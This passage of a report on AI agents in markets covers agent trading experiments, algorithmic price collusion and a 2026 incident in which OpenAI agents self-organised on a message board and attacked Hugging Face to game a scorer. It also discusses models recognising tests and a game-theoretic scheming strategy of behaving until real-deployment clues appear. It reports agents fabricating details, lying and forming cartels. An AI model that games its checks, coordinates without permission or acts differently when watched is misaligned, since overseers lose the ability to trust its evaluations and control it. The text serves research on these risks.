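Anthropic therefore compared the same item across markets. For example, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35. The ruby's quality, the owner's lowest acceptable price and the owner's instructions were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

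Luck could still explain it for a single ruby, which is why the comparison needs many items. In the two mixed markets, 44 items sold both times, once through each model, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. The estimates in the table come from a larger calculation, which includes 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets and also takes account of the buyer's model:

price = item's usual level + market's usual level + 2.68 × S − 2.45 × B

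Here S is 1 if the seller's agent is Opus and 0 if it is Haiku, and B is the same for the buyer's agent. Suppose two Haiku agents would trade an old lamp for $12. The formula predicts a price of $14.68 if only the seller switches to Opus, $9.55 if only the buyer does, and $12.23, close to the original $12, if both do.

Most of the price advantage therefore comes at the other side's expense. As with the application-writing agents in the job market, it largely disappears once everybody has the better agent. The deal totals show no sign that better agents also benefit everyone by finding deals that weaker ones miss. The real market, where everyone had Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199. Some of the Opus users' extra deals in the mixed markets may have been ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

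Comparing sales of the same item across markets can't control for who buys it. A bicycle may go to a keen buyer in one market and a lukewarm one in another. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. The estimates would then overstate how well Opus haggles, but not how useful it is, since most sellers would want an agent that finds keener buyers.

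Neither of the mixed markets was the real one, so nobody lost money by having Haiku as their agent. But the agents had the same instructions in every market, so there is little reason to think they would have bargained differently if a mixed market had been the real one.

### A disadvantage that people didn't notice

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of their deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents. Opus users rated their satisfaction with their deals 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off.

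The folding bike is an example of how this can happen. When a Haiku agent sold it, the same buyer paid $38 instead of $65. If both agents followed their instructions, the seller was willing to take $38 and the buyer to pay $65, so they had a surplus of at least $27 to divide. At $38, the seller still got rid of a broken bike at an acceptable price and had no obvious reason to complain.

Project Deal's survey showed participants their results from all four markets, without the names of the models, and asked them to rank the four. Baronchelli (2026) writes in *Who governs the swarm?* that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got, which describes an ordinary market well but isn't quite what happened in Project Deal. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

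Even after seeing both agents' results, many people chose the weaker agent's. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the two agents had bought and sold different things, and someone who really wants a particular book won't much mind that the other agent would have saved them $3.

The survey was also too small to be conclusive. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A preference of 17 to 11 might well be real, and a larger survey could detect it. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the questionnaire, and those who dropped out may have been less happy with their agents. The evidence for the price gap is therefore stronger than the evidence that people don't notice it. In a real market, however, people would be even less likely to notice, because nobody would show them three alternative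 outcomes.

### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants asked Claude in the interview for a friendly negotiator, while others wanted a tough one that would start with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more. But these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, and adjusting for this reduced the difference to about $1, which was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which was also well within the range of chance. Aggressive instructions also did not significantly affect whether an item sold.

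The adjustment is reasonable if people who ask for toughness just own more expensive things. But it may remove too much, because opening with a high price is a common way to bargain aggressively. If some of the $6 came from that tactic, it is part of the effect Anthropic was trying to measure. Even apart from this problem, the evidence on instructions is weaker than the evidence on models, because participants chose their own instructions while models were assigned at random.

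In the MIT competition, by contrast, prompts mattered a lot. Entrants wrote their instructions in order to win and could practise first, whereas Anthropic's employees mentioned their preferred style in a short interview. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 finding by Imas, Lee and Misra that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform. The safest reading is that asking an agent to be tough isn't enough to get a better price.

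### An exchange of books

When the participants in Project Deal met to collect their purchases, one received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. His agent had guessed his taste correctly but didn't know he had that snowboard. Another agent, while arranging for the person it represented to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up details about that person's life, including a recent move to a new home. Anthropic suspects that the agent had slipped into playing a human chatting online.

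Both agents knew too little about the people they represented. Project Deal had no good way to measure how much people lost as a result, because its interviews recorded only a few wishes and prices. Measuring that would have required an independent record of what people liked.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled trial that included such a record. Employees in six offices each brought in a book they wanted to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading. Their agents then pitched books, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy.

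Participants also ranked ten books, and the experimenters compared each person's ranking with the agent's. The agent and its owner put the same book first in 61% of the 45 possible pairs, or about 27. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though random guessing would get 50%.

Once on the trading floor, the agents traded well, according to Anthropic, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their owners. A rough calculation shows how much damage such ignorance can do. Suppose two agents swap books because each believes that its owner would prefer the other's. If each belief is independently right 61% of the time, the possible results are:

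- both owners are better off: 0.61 × 0.61 ≈ 37%
- one gains and the other loses: 2 × 0.61 × 0.39 ≈ 48%
- both are worse off: 0.39 × 0.39 ≈ 15%

Both agents acted correctly given what they believed, yet the swap helps both owners only slightly more than a third of the time. If an agent is wrong about which book its owner prefers, haggling better only makes it more likely to get the wrong one. The actual losses are probably smaller than this suggests, because agents presumably make most of their mistakes about books that their owners like almost equally.

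### Replaying a real market

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and reports that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This agrees with Project Deal and is better evidence, because here the experimenters varied the instructions. In Project Deal, the people who gave tough instructions also set higher prices, so it was hard to separate the effects of the instructions from those of the prices.

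Whether models matter more than instructions must still depend on which models and instructions are compared. The gap between a developer's smallest and largest models is wide, and a request to be friendly or firm is a mild instruction. The agent at MIT that tricked others into revealing their limits gained a great deal from its prompt, and a prompt like that might matter more than the choice between two models of similar strength.

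Using real people's preferences makes a replay more informative than an ordinary simulation. In Magentic Marketplace, for example, the experimenters invented Alice's wish for flautas and live music, so they could give her agent a complete description of it. That kind of simulation can't show the effects of poor descriptions, which were the main source of loss in the book exchange.

The owners' rankings also provide a benchmark. Suppose the best possible distribution of the books, judged by what people really like, is worth 100 points. The best distribution the agents could have reached from what they knew is worth 70, and the one they reached is worth 65. The agents then lost 30 points through missing knowledge and 5 through poor trading. Without the owners' rankings, a researcher would see only the agents' own view of the result and could easily think the market had worked almost perfectly.

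The repetitions, however, have to come from simulation. The same employees couldn't usefully trade the same books 40 times, because they would remember the earlier rounds and might have read some of the books. Their agents remember nothing unless the experimenters let them, so every replay can start from the same position. Repeating a market unchanged also shows how much its outcome varies by chance, and Project Deal had only two markets of each type to judge that from.

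Replays are limited because the people in them can't react to what their agents do. Someone whose agent got them a novel they hated would give it better instructions next time or stop using it, but in every replay the owner's preferences and five-minute chat stay the same. Running dozens of replays also makes the estimates more precise only for the people who took part, and we can't learn from them whether other people's tastes would be harder to guess.

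### Colleagues, small stakes and a single developer

Everyone in both trials worked for an AI company, and the participants in Project Deal had volunteered. They were probably better than most people at explaining to a language model what they wanted. They also knew their trading partners. One participant asked his agent to be generous because he was dealing with coworkers and didn't want to seem like a haggler. People who sell to strangers have less reason to avoid haggling.

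The stakes were small too. Hardly anyone checks whether a $12 purchase could have cost $10, but many people would look up the usual price before buying a car. So the unnoticed disadvantage might be a smaller share of the price in large purchases. It could still add up to a lot of money over hundreds of small ones.

A bigger limitation is that cheating offered little reward. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and people could instruct only their own agents. In the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, by contrast, journalists could talk directly to an agent that ran a shop, and they persuaded it to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

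Anthropic reported that in an earlier trial of a shop run by a Claude agent, customers immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items, but it sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It also did nothing about an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that it could have bought for $15. Humans did the persuading in both shops, but a dishonest principal could tell an agent to try the same tricks. The low level of trouble in Project Deal is therefore almost no evidence of how much fraud a public market would have.

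All the agents in Project Deal were Claude models, and they may have been unusually friendly to each other. When the agent buying ping-pong balls mentioned that it was Claude, the seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". This is only one conversation, but agents from rival developers might not be as friendly to each other.

Anthropic also designed the trials, analysed them and chose what to publish. It charges more for its larger models, so the finding that they get better deals is convenient for it, although it also drew attention to the inequality this could cause. Baronchelli is an outside researcher, but he relies on Anthropic's figures. An independent team could test the main result by repeating the experiment with models from several developers.

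Some of the findings depend on these conditions much less than others. One successful market is enough to prove that agents can trade for people without a set procedure, whoever the people were. The price gap between strong and weak agents probably also exists elsewhere, because the models were assigned at random and weaker buyers' agents also overpaid in the simulated retail negotiations that Stanford HAI described. The gap in dollars could be quite different in another market, especially one where stronger agents try to exploit weaker ones. The finding that tough instructions don't help is the least certain, because it is based on mild requests among colleagues.

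Missing knowledge would be a problem beyond Anthropic's staff too, since few people can describe their tastes completely in five minutes, but it may be the easiest problem to reduce. An agent that could read its owner's old orders and messages would have known about the snowboard, though it would also have more private information it could reveal. Replaying the book exchange with better-informed agents would show how much of the loss disappears.

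## What deployed multi-agent systems have done

The agents in Anthropic's trials haggled over small items on behalf of coworkers. Companies have used software to set prices for the public for much longer, and the results are unusually well documented for German petrol stations. Every station must report a price change within a minute, and apps then show drivers the new price.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

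Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these reports to study what happened after machine-learning pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. They had prices for about 16,000 stations from January 2016 to December 2018, and estimated each station's margin by subtracting the regional wholesale price from the station's price.

Assad and colleagues couldn't see which stations used the software, because neither the stations nor the software companies publish this. They inferred it from sudden shifts in habits that the software should affect, such as how often a station changes its price and how quickly it reacts to a rival. For each habit, a statistical test picked the week with the sharpest shift. A single shift could have many causes, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two shifts came within four weeks of each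 other. Their 2021 draft used three habits and classed about 30% of stations as adopters, while the later version used four and classed about 20%. Most of the shifts came in mid-2017, when suppliers were advertising the software in Germany.

Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, since a good manager might both buy the software and earn higher margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may pay part of the software's cost, and its decision to do so shouldn't depend on who manages any one station.

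According to the 2021 draft, adopters with no rival in their postcode earned no more than before. In postcodes with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted. When both adopted, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, and prices rose by 4 cents per litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

The rise didn't come until about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs. A station also became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. We would expect this if the programs had gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable, as Calvano's simulated sellers did.

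The estimated size of the effect has changed between versions. A 2020 draft by Assad and her co-authors reported a 28% rise where both stations had adopted. The accepted version, which also covers postcodes with three stations, reports a rise of almost 40% where all had adopted, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), a summary by Clark and Ershov, two of the four researchers. Hammond and colleagues still cite the 28% figure, as do Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025). But every version found a rise only where all the local rivals had adopted.

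### Other reasons why margins might rise

Hammond and colleagues write that these results strongly suggest the algorithms adapted in order to collude. That claim is too strong for the data, because nobody observed the software. One company that a trade magazine named as a supplier told the researchers it had never been active in Germany.

The breaks could reflect something else that raises margins, such as a brand's new pricing policy. Using the brand to predict adoption wouldn't rule this out, because head office may have changed its policy and introduced the software at the same time. But a new policy should also have raised margins at stations without rivals and at stations that adopted alone, so it doesn't explain the pattern well. Better demand forecasts don't explain it well either, because stations without rivals should also profit from them.

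Even if the software did raise margins, it may not have learned to collude. Assad and colleagues found only one detailed description of such a program, and the program seemed closer to the kind that adapts to past prices than to the kind that experiments. In theory, a program that adapts to past prices can't learn to collude if it maximises only its immediate profit. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a study of simulated firms, points out that the German data don't show any learning inside the algorithms.

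The two stations may also have bought the same program. If so, it could have used data from both to coordinate their prices, without either station's software having to learn about the other's. Clark and Ershov say they can't tell from the data whether this happened or separate programs learned to coordinate, and they want competition authorities to find out who uses which software. The answer would affect the remedy, since a regulator could more easily forbid one supplier from pooling its customers' data than forbid two programs from reacting to public prices.

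### Batteries that share a bidding program

Large batteries in Australia's electricity market charge when power is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Their owners mostly leave the bidding to software, and a researcher could see which competitors used the same program. Two programs, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, handle the bidding for two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software is known.

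Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, tested whether batteries on the same program behave as if they had a single owner. Suppose a battery is holding back power by asking more than the market price. Selling it would earn the owner an extra $300, but the lower market price would cost rival owners' batteries on the same program $500. If the program gives those rivals' profits a weight of λ, selling is worth

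300 − 500λ

An owner who cares only about their own profit has a λ of 0, so the program sells. At a λ of 1, the value is −$200, so the program holds the power back.

To estimate the actual λ, Eschenbaum took real bids, altered them, and calculated the prices and profits that would have followed under the market's rules. In the evening peak, the estimate was close to 1, meaning that batteries gave up profitable sales that would have hurt rivals on the same program. The effect appeared only when the program controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. The effect cost consumers an estimated $5.5 million a year.

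Eschenbaum also tried 500 groups of similar batteries that used different programs, and none explained the behaviour as well. This is stronger evidence about the mechanism than the German study's, although it doesn't show whether anyone designed the software to protect rivals' profits. The cost is a rough estimate, because the calculation holds everyone else's bids fixed.

A reform in July 2025 made public how much energy the batteries had stored. They then responded better to shortages, but the bids of batteries on the same program moved more closely together. More information also had mixed effects in the simulated auctions where agents learned each other's limits.

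Researchers disagree about how much such studies have established. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on language models as sellers, calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises real prices "substantial", and also cites studies of online shops. Bichler and colleagues say researchers dispute how large a threat self-learning programs pose outside the petrol market. Both views can be right, because software can raise prices without learning to collude.

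### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. That September, the two federal market regulators published a joint report describing a chain of reactions between trading programs, none of which was especially sophisticated.

Early that afternoon, when prices were already falling, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell the equivalent of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so if traders had exchanged 10,000 contracts, it would sell 900. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, so this rule seems cautious.

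High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, but they don't like to hold large positions, so they soon began to sell, often to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Passing the same contracts around raised the volume without bringing in new buyers. The selling program's target rose with volume, and at 50,000 contracts a minute it would be 4,500, so the program sold faster as demand was disappearing.

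The exchange's safety system then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. But the disturbance had spread to individual shares, which many automated traders had stopped trading. A few shares sold for a cent, and others for $100,000.

The exchange disputed this account, arguing that the big order was a small part of the day's trading and that the company had sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising again. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues later found that high-frequency traders had traded much the same way during the crash as on the three days before. If so, trading that did no harm on an ordinary day became part of a crash when a very large seller arrived.

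In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with trying to move prices by placing large orders he meant to cancel. They said he had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders. A later analysis by Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Greg Laughlin concluded that his orders probably hadn't caused it. Investigators had detailed records of the trades but still couldn't agree on the cause, because nobody can rerun that afternoon without the big sale or without Sarao's orders.

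### Moltbook and its human users

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a social network where only AI agents were supposed to post, though people could watch. Within days, newspapers reported that agents had founded a religion and were discussing how to hide their conversations from humans. It looked like a chance to observe a huge population of agents that nobody was directing.

The site's claim of about 1.5 million agents was misleading. The security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned them and that the site had no way to check whether a post came from an agent or a person. A registered agent also may never do anything.

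David Holtz of Columbia University analysed the first few days of posts and found little conversation between the agents. More than 90% of comments received no reply, and about a third of all messages were exact copies of others. The network did resemble a human one in some respects. For example, a few accounts did most of the posting.

The researcher Ning Li tried to separate the agents' own behaviour from that of their owners. Most of the agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person was prompting the agent. None of the famous episodes Li traced started with an account that was clearly running by itself. At one point, four accounts had produced about a third of all comments.

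The timing of posts is only indirect evidence of whether an agent or its owner decided what to say. An agent that posts every few hours may be following its owner's instruction to preach, while one that posts irregularly may have chosen its own words. The models had also learned from human forums and science fiction, so an agent that announced a machine religion may have been imitating a familiar kind of story. These studies leave open whether agents can form a society, but they show that the press couldn't tell from striking posts whether these agents had formed one.

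### How the attack on Hugging Face began

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, interacted a great deal. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started experiments with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone on exploiting flaws in software. Some had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat and discovered the others were mostly from this group.

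One of the agents set up a message board that evening. Within a few hours, more than 50 had joined and sent over 1,000 messages. OpenAI later let three outside investigators examine the records, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They counted about 1,200 agents on the board and over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

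The agents' first messages were mostly questions and requests. Later they mainly shared information, and some with identical tasks formed teams. Dozens or hundreds worked together on projects that no single agent could have completed. Some ran experiments that might make them fail their own task but would give the others useful information.

One agent, the designated successor to the one that had started the board, became an important organiser. It noted in its private reasoning that it should build a way to delegate, "not own everything". While active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and agents passed parts of their assignments on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that came directly or indirectly from the organiser. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%. The agents also agreed on signals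 such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to manage the work.

Here, agents that were supposed to be isolated built a forum and then divided the work among hundreds of participants, whereas the agents in Anthropic's workspace experiments had a forum from the start.

### What the agents wanted

An automatic scorer decided whether each agent had passed, so the agents with impossible tasks all wanted a way to make it pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack grew out of the search for one, and that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

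The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in its own analysis, published the same day, that the agents wanted the answers. The investigators' account of the motive is more credible because they had about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought, while the foundation relied on public evidence, including a talk by OpenAI researchers. The goal was narrow in both accounts, and neither describes agents that wanted to harm Hugging Face for its own sake.

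It is harder to say how much the agents influenced each other. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing the same, which suggests that bad behaviour spread through the group. But the Cooperative AI Foundation points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them. They were probably not typical, so even though 700 of them joined the attack, most agents might not have. Researchers could separate influence from selection by showing the board to randomly chosen agents.

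*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that knew about the attack, recognised it as malicious and did not join. The Foundation knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report the others or stop them.

OpenAI believes its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to work as assistants to a coordinating agent. The Foundation notes that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, though apparently less seriously. Anthropic probably uses similar training but hasn't confirmed it. If this training explains most of the behaviour, developers could change the training. It would be more worrying if agents coordinate without permission simply because that helps them finish difficult tasks.

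The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. The incident shows that a large group of agents can organise itself and do real damage, but we can't infer from it how often agents would do so under normal supervision.

### Lessons from three incidents

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that a group of agents can be dangerous even if each member seems safe. This is one of the lessons it draws from the Hugging Face attack, the British tests and a spying campaign in which human hackers used groups of Claude agents. The Hugging Face attack supports the claim at least with respect to what agents are able to do, since sharing methods made them more effective.

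Copies of a model can also go wrong together, even if none has a lasting harmful goal. A developer that looks only for agents with secret long-term plans would miss this risk. The Foundation therefore recommends monitoring a group with a model from a different family than its members.

It also predicts that groups which escape control will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck alone and look for help. This is plausible, but the Foundation admits that the evidence is mixed. The agents in July sought each other out after getting stuck, but over several days they never pursued a goal larger than passing their test.

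Finally, the Foundation warns that fixing one kind of failure may cause another. Training agents to cooperate may make them too willing to join a harmful group, while training them to resist manipulation may make them ruthless. The vending-machine contests provide some evidence of the second effect. Anthropic attributed Claude's lies and cartels there to training for business tasks and training against hostile agents, and these behaviours disappeared when it left that training out for Opus 4.8. Other differences between the model versions may also have contributed to the change.

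### Bargaining with suppliers

Companies have used software to negotiate with suppliers for several years, but most of the published data come from the firms that sell or use it. The best-known case is a chatbot that Walmart bought from the company Pactum. According to a 2022 article in *Harvard Business Review*, the chatbot reached deals with 64% of the suppliers in a pilot and saved Walmart 1.5% on average.

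Two of the article's four authors worked for Walmart. The article compared the 64% with the company's own target of 20%, not with the results of human buyers who dealt with similar suppliers, so it is unclear how much of the saving was due to the software. The case shows that a large company was willing to let software make deals. But people represented the suppliers, so it shows almost nothing about what happens when both sides use agents.

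### What observation adds and what it lacks

Observers of a deployed system can discover things that nobody thought to put into a simulation. OpenAI's experiments didn't include a message board or an organiser. In 2010, the selling program's designers presumably didn't expect other programs to make it sell faster by passing the same contracts back and forth. Researchers can reproduce such events in a simulation once they know about them, but a simulation may not produce them if its designers left out the channel or the type of trader that made them possible.

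Governments can also pass new laws while algorithms are setting prices in a real market, which never happened to the sellers in the simulated markets. German petrol stations changed prices an average of 18 times a day in early 2024, up from four or five in 2014, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary of an inquiry by the German competition authority. The authority saw signs that fewer drivers were trying to buy when prices were low, mainly because prices had become harder to follow. By April 2026, Germany had passed a law that lets stations raise prices only once a day (Rengier and Preetz, 2026, *Tackling High Fuel Prices*). The law was meant to bring down high fuel prices, not to regulate algorithms, but it changes the rules under which the algorithms set prices.

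Researchers could also use the new rule to study how much the speed of price changes matters, but it applies to every German station at once, so no similar stations remain under the old rule for comparison. If margins fall, the cause could be the new rule, the oil price or a change in demand. Reed Smith says studies of similar rules in other countries have been inconclusive. An experimenter could simulate the same week with and without the rule.

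Access to records is another problem. The petrol researchers saw every price but none of the software. The Hugging Face investigators saw the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They admit that they made some decisions about how to write the report partly to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, though they stand by their conclusions. METR has since called for broader investigations that look for causes in a model's training, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported.

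Even complete records of an incident don't show how common such incidents are. If a developer ran experiments as large as OpenAI's and one led to an attack, the records of that attack would look the same whether the developer had run ten experiments (a rate of 10%) or 1,000 (0.1%). Developers rarely publish how many of their experiments passed without trouble, and newspapers have little reason to report those experiments. The petrol study doesn't have this problem, because every German station must report its prices, including those where nothing unusual happened.

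## When a simulation result carries over to deployment

Few markets have records as complete as those of German petrol stations, so researchers often have to judge from a simulation alone whether its result would hold in a real market. The answer depends on what they want to claim. Suppose sellers' agents form a cartel in 20 of 100 simulated bicycle markets. Researchers might claim that such cartels can happen, or that some feature of the market causes them. They might go further and claim that cartels would form in a fifth of real markets, or that bicycle prices would stay high permanently.

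### Four kinds of claim

A *possibility claim*, which says that deployed agents could behave in a certain way, needs only one clear case in simulation, provided the simulated agents had no information, tool or ability that deployed agents would lack. The GPT-4 sellers that kept prices high without instructions to collude support the claim that deployed agents could do the same. The absence of a behavior in simulation is much weaker evidence that it won't occur in deployment. Even if no cartel forms in 100 simulated markets, one may still form in a real market, where agents may have ways to communicate that the experimenters left out.

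A *causal claim* is about the effect of a single factor. To support one, the experimenter must change only that factor and repeat the runs often enough to rule out chance. For the claim to carry over to deployment, the factor must also work the same way in the real market. For example, simulated auctions became less efficient when agents learned each other's exact limits, but those agents could bid only once. The harm might be smaller in a market where agents can revise their bids.

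For a *frequency claim*, the simulation also needs the right mix of situations. Suppose half of the simulated bicycle markets have two sellers, who form a cartel 35% of the time, and half have ten sellers, who do so 5% of the time. The overall rate is 20%. If only a tenth of real markets have two sellers, the real rate is

0.1 × 35% + 0.9 × 5% = 8%

even if every simulated agent behaved exactly like a deployed one. Mythos 5's 98% truce rate has this problem, because it comes from one kind of conflict.

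A *long-run claim* describes where a market will end up after everyone has reacted to everyone else. To support one, a simulation must accurately model how firms, customers, developers and governments change their behaviour over time. In *Agent Bazaar*, the survivor of a price war charged over three times its costs, but a real firm charging that much might soon attract new competitors.

### Models that recognise a test

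A model may behave differently in a simulated market because it recognises the market as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 test runs and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and asked them which were tests. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each beat their predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

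Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so their results are closer to an upper limit on what models notice than to a measure of how often models think about being tested. Researchers also can't rely on models to say when they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open models differed between test questions and real users' questions. On questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model suspected a test. An experimenter who only searched the agents' written reasoning for such suspicions would find few.

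Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. The evidence on whether it does is mixed, even about the direction of the change. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more when its internal signals of fake or suspicious content were suppressed. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a note telling models they were in a test greatly reduced a bias in almost all of them. Anthropic, however, found hints of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8 with "only modest behavioral effects".

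According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in records of real programming work. The models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, which is the opposite of what people usually fear. They mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

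The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. Models that guessed correctly respected the warning 61.3% of the time. Those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions respected it only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they thought the warning itself was a trick. The researchers could only approximately match test cases with real ones, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

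Agents that suspect they are being tested may change their behavior, which is a serious problem for simulated markets because agents can easily misread what is being tested. A seller's agent might volunteer that the bicycle's brakes are worn if it suspects a test of honesty, or haggle harder than it would for a real owner if it suspects a test of bargaining skill. Even a claim that agents could cheat in deployment can fail if an agent cheats in the simulation only because it has worked out that nobody will get hurt.

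More realistic simulations may help, but it isn't obvious which details matter. Infobae reports that models can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers. The abstract of *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models' awareness of being evaluated depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. If this holds for simulated markets, giving an agent an errand that somebody might want done would help more than inventing a detailed history for the simulated shop.

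### Why more tests may not help

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out what a company learns when an AI system passes its tests. In the paper's example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and uses it for 10,000 real jobs only if it never planted a security hole in a test. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and wants to plant holes.

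If a misaligned assistant planted a hole in 1% of all jobs, whatever the circumstances, its chance of passing would be

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. Passing would then be excellent evidence that the assistant was safe. But an assistant that always recognises a test can behave perfectly 1,000 times and start planting holes afterwards. The company's suspicion should stay at 50%, however many tests it adds.

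Now suppose the tests are so realistic that the assistant can't tell them from real jobs. It has to choose one probability p of planting a hole and use it everywhere. If it cares only about the number of holes in real jobs, it maximises

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

which gives p = 1/1001. It then has about a 37% chance of passing, after which it plants about ten holes. Passing should lower the company's suspicion from 50% to

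0.37/(0.37 + 1) ≈ 27%

Realistic tests therefore catch most misaligned assistants and force the rest to behave well nearly all the time.

In the most awkward case, which lies in between, an assistant may usually be unsure whether it is in a test or a real job, but occasionally see something that could appear only in a real job, such as news from after the company wrote its tests. If such clues are common enough, its best plan is to behave until it sees one, so extra tests again reveal nothing. Similarly, running a simulated market 10,000 times instead of 1,000 makes an estimate more precise but no more relevant to deployment.

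Kovařík and colleagues discuss several objections. Some people would wait for better evidence that AI systems scheme. Kovařík and colleagues reply that successful scheming might go unnoticed and that solutions take time to develop. Others expect developers to make tests indistinguishable from reality, but the measurements from 2026 suggest that developers haven't managed this yet. Still others worry that testing is bound to fail for superintelligent systems, so improving it creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for that far from conclusive.

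Their model describes a worst case, in which the AI system plans consistently and cares only about what happens after release. OpenAI's six models don't fit that description, since they did worse in the test than in real use. A simulated market can therefore give misleading results because its agents misunderstand what the experimenter wants, long before they are capable of careful deception.

### Prompts, software and new models

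Small details of a simulation can matter as much as the factor under study. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) describes a result that had looked convincing but came mostly from such details. In its simulation, hotel agents sold rooms with extras such as breakfast or a high floor. To protect buyers, two rules barred sellers from asking about a buyer's budget and from forcing optional extras into the basic price. The rules seemed to raise total welfare with all three model sizes.

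But the sellers subject to the rules also used a different offer form, which let buyers decline single extras. Sellers without the rules could offer only a complete package, to take or leave. When Zhu and Chang gave everyone the same form, most of the benefit disappeared:

| Size of model (parameters) | Welfare gain, different forms | Welfare gain, same form |
|---|---|---|
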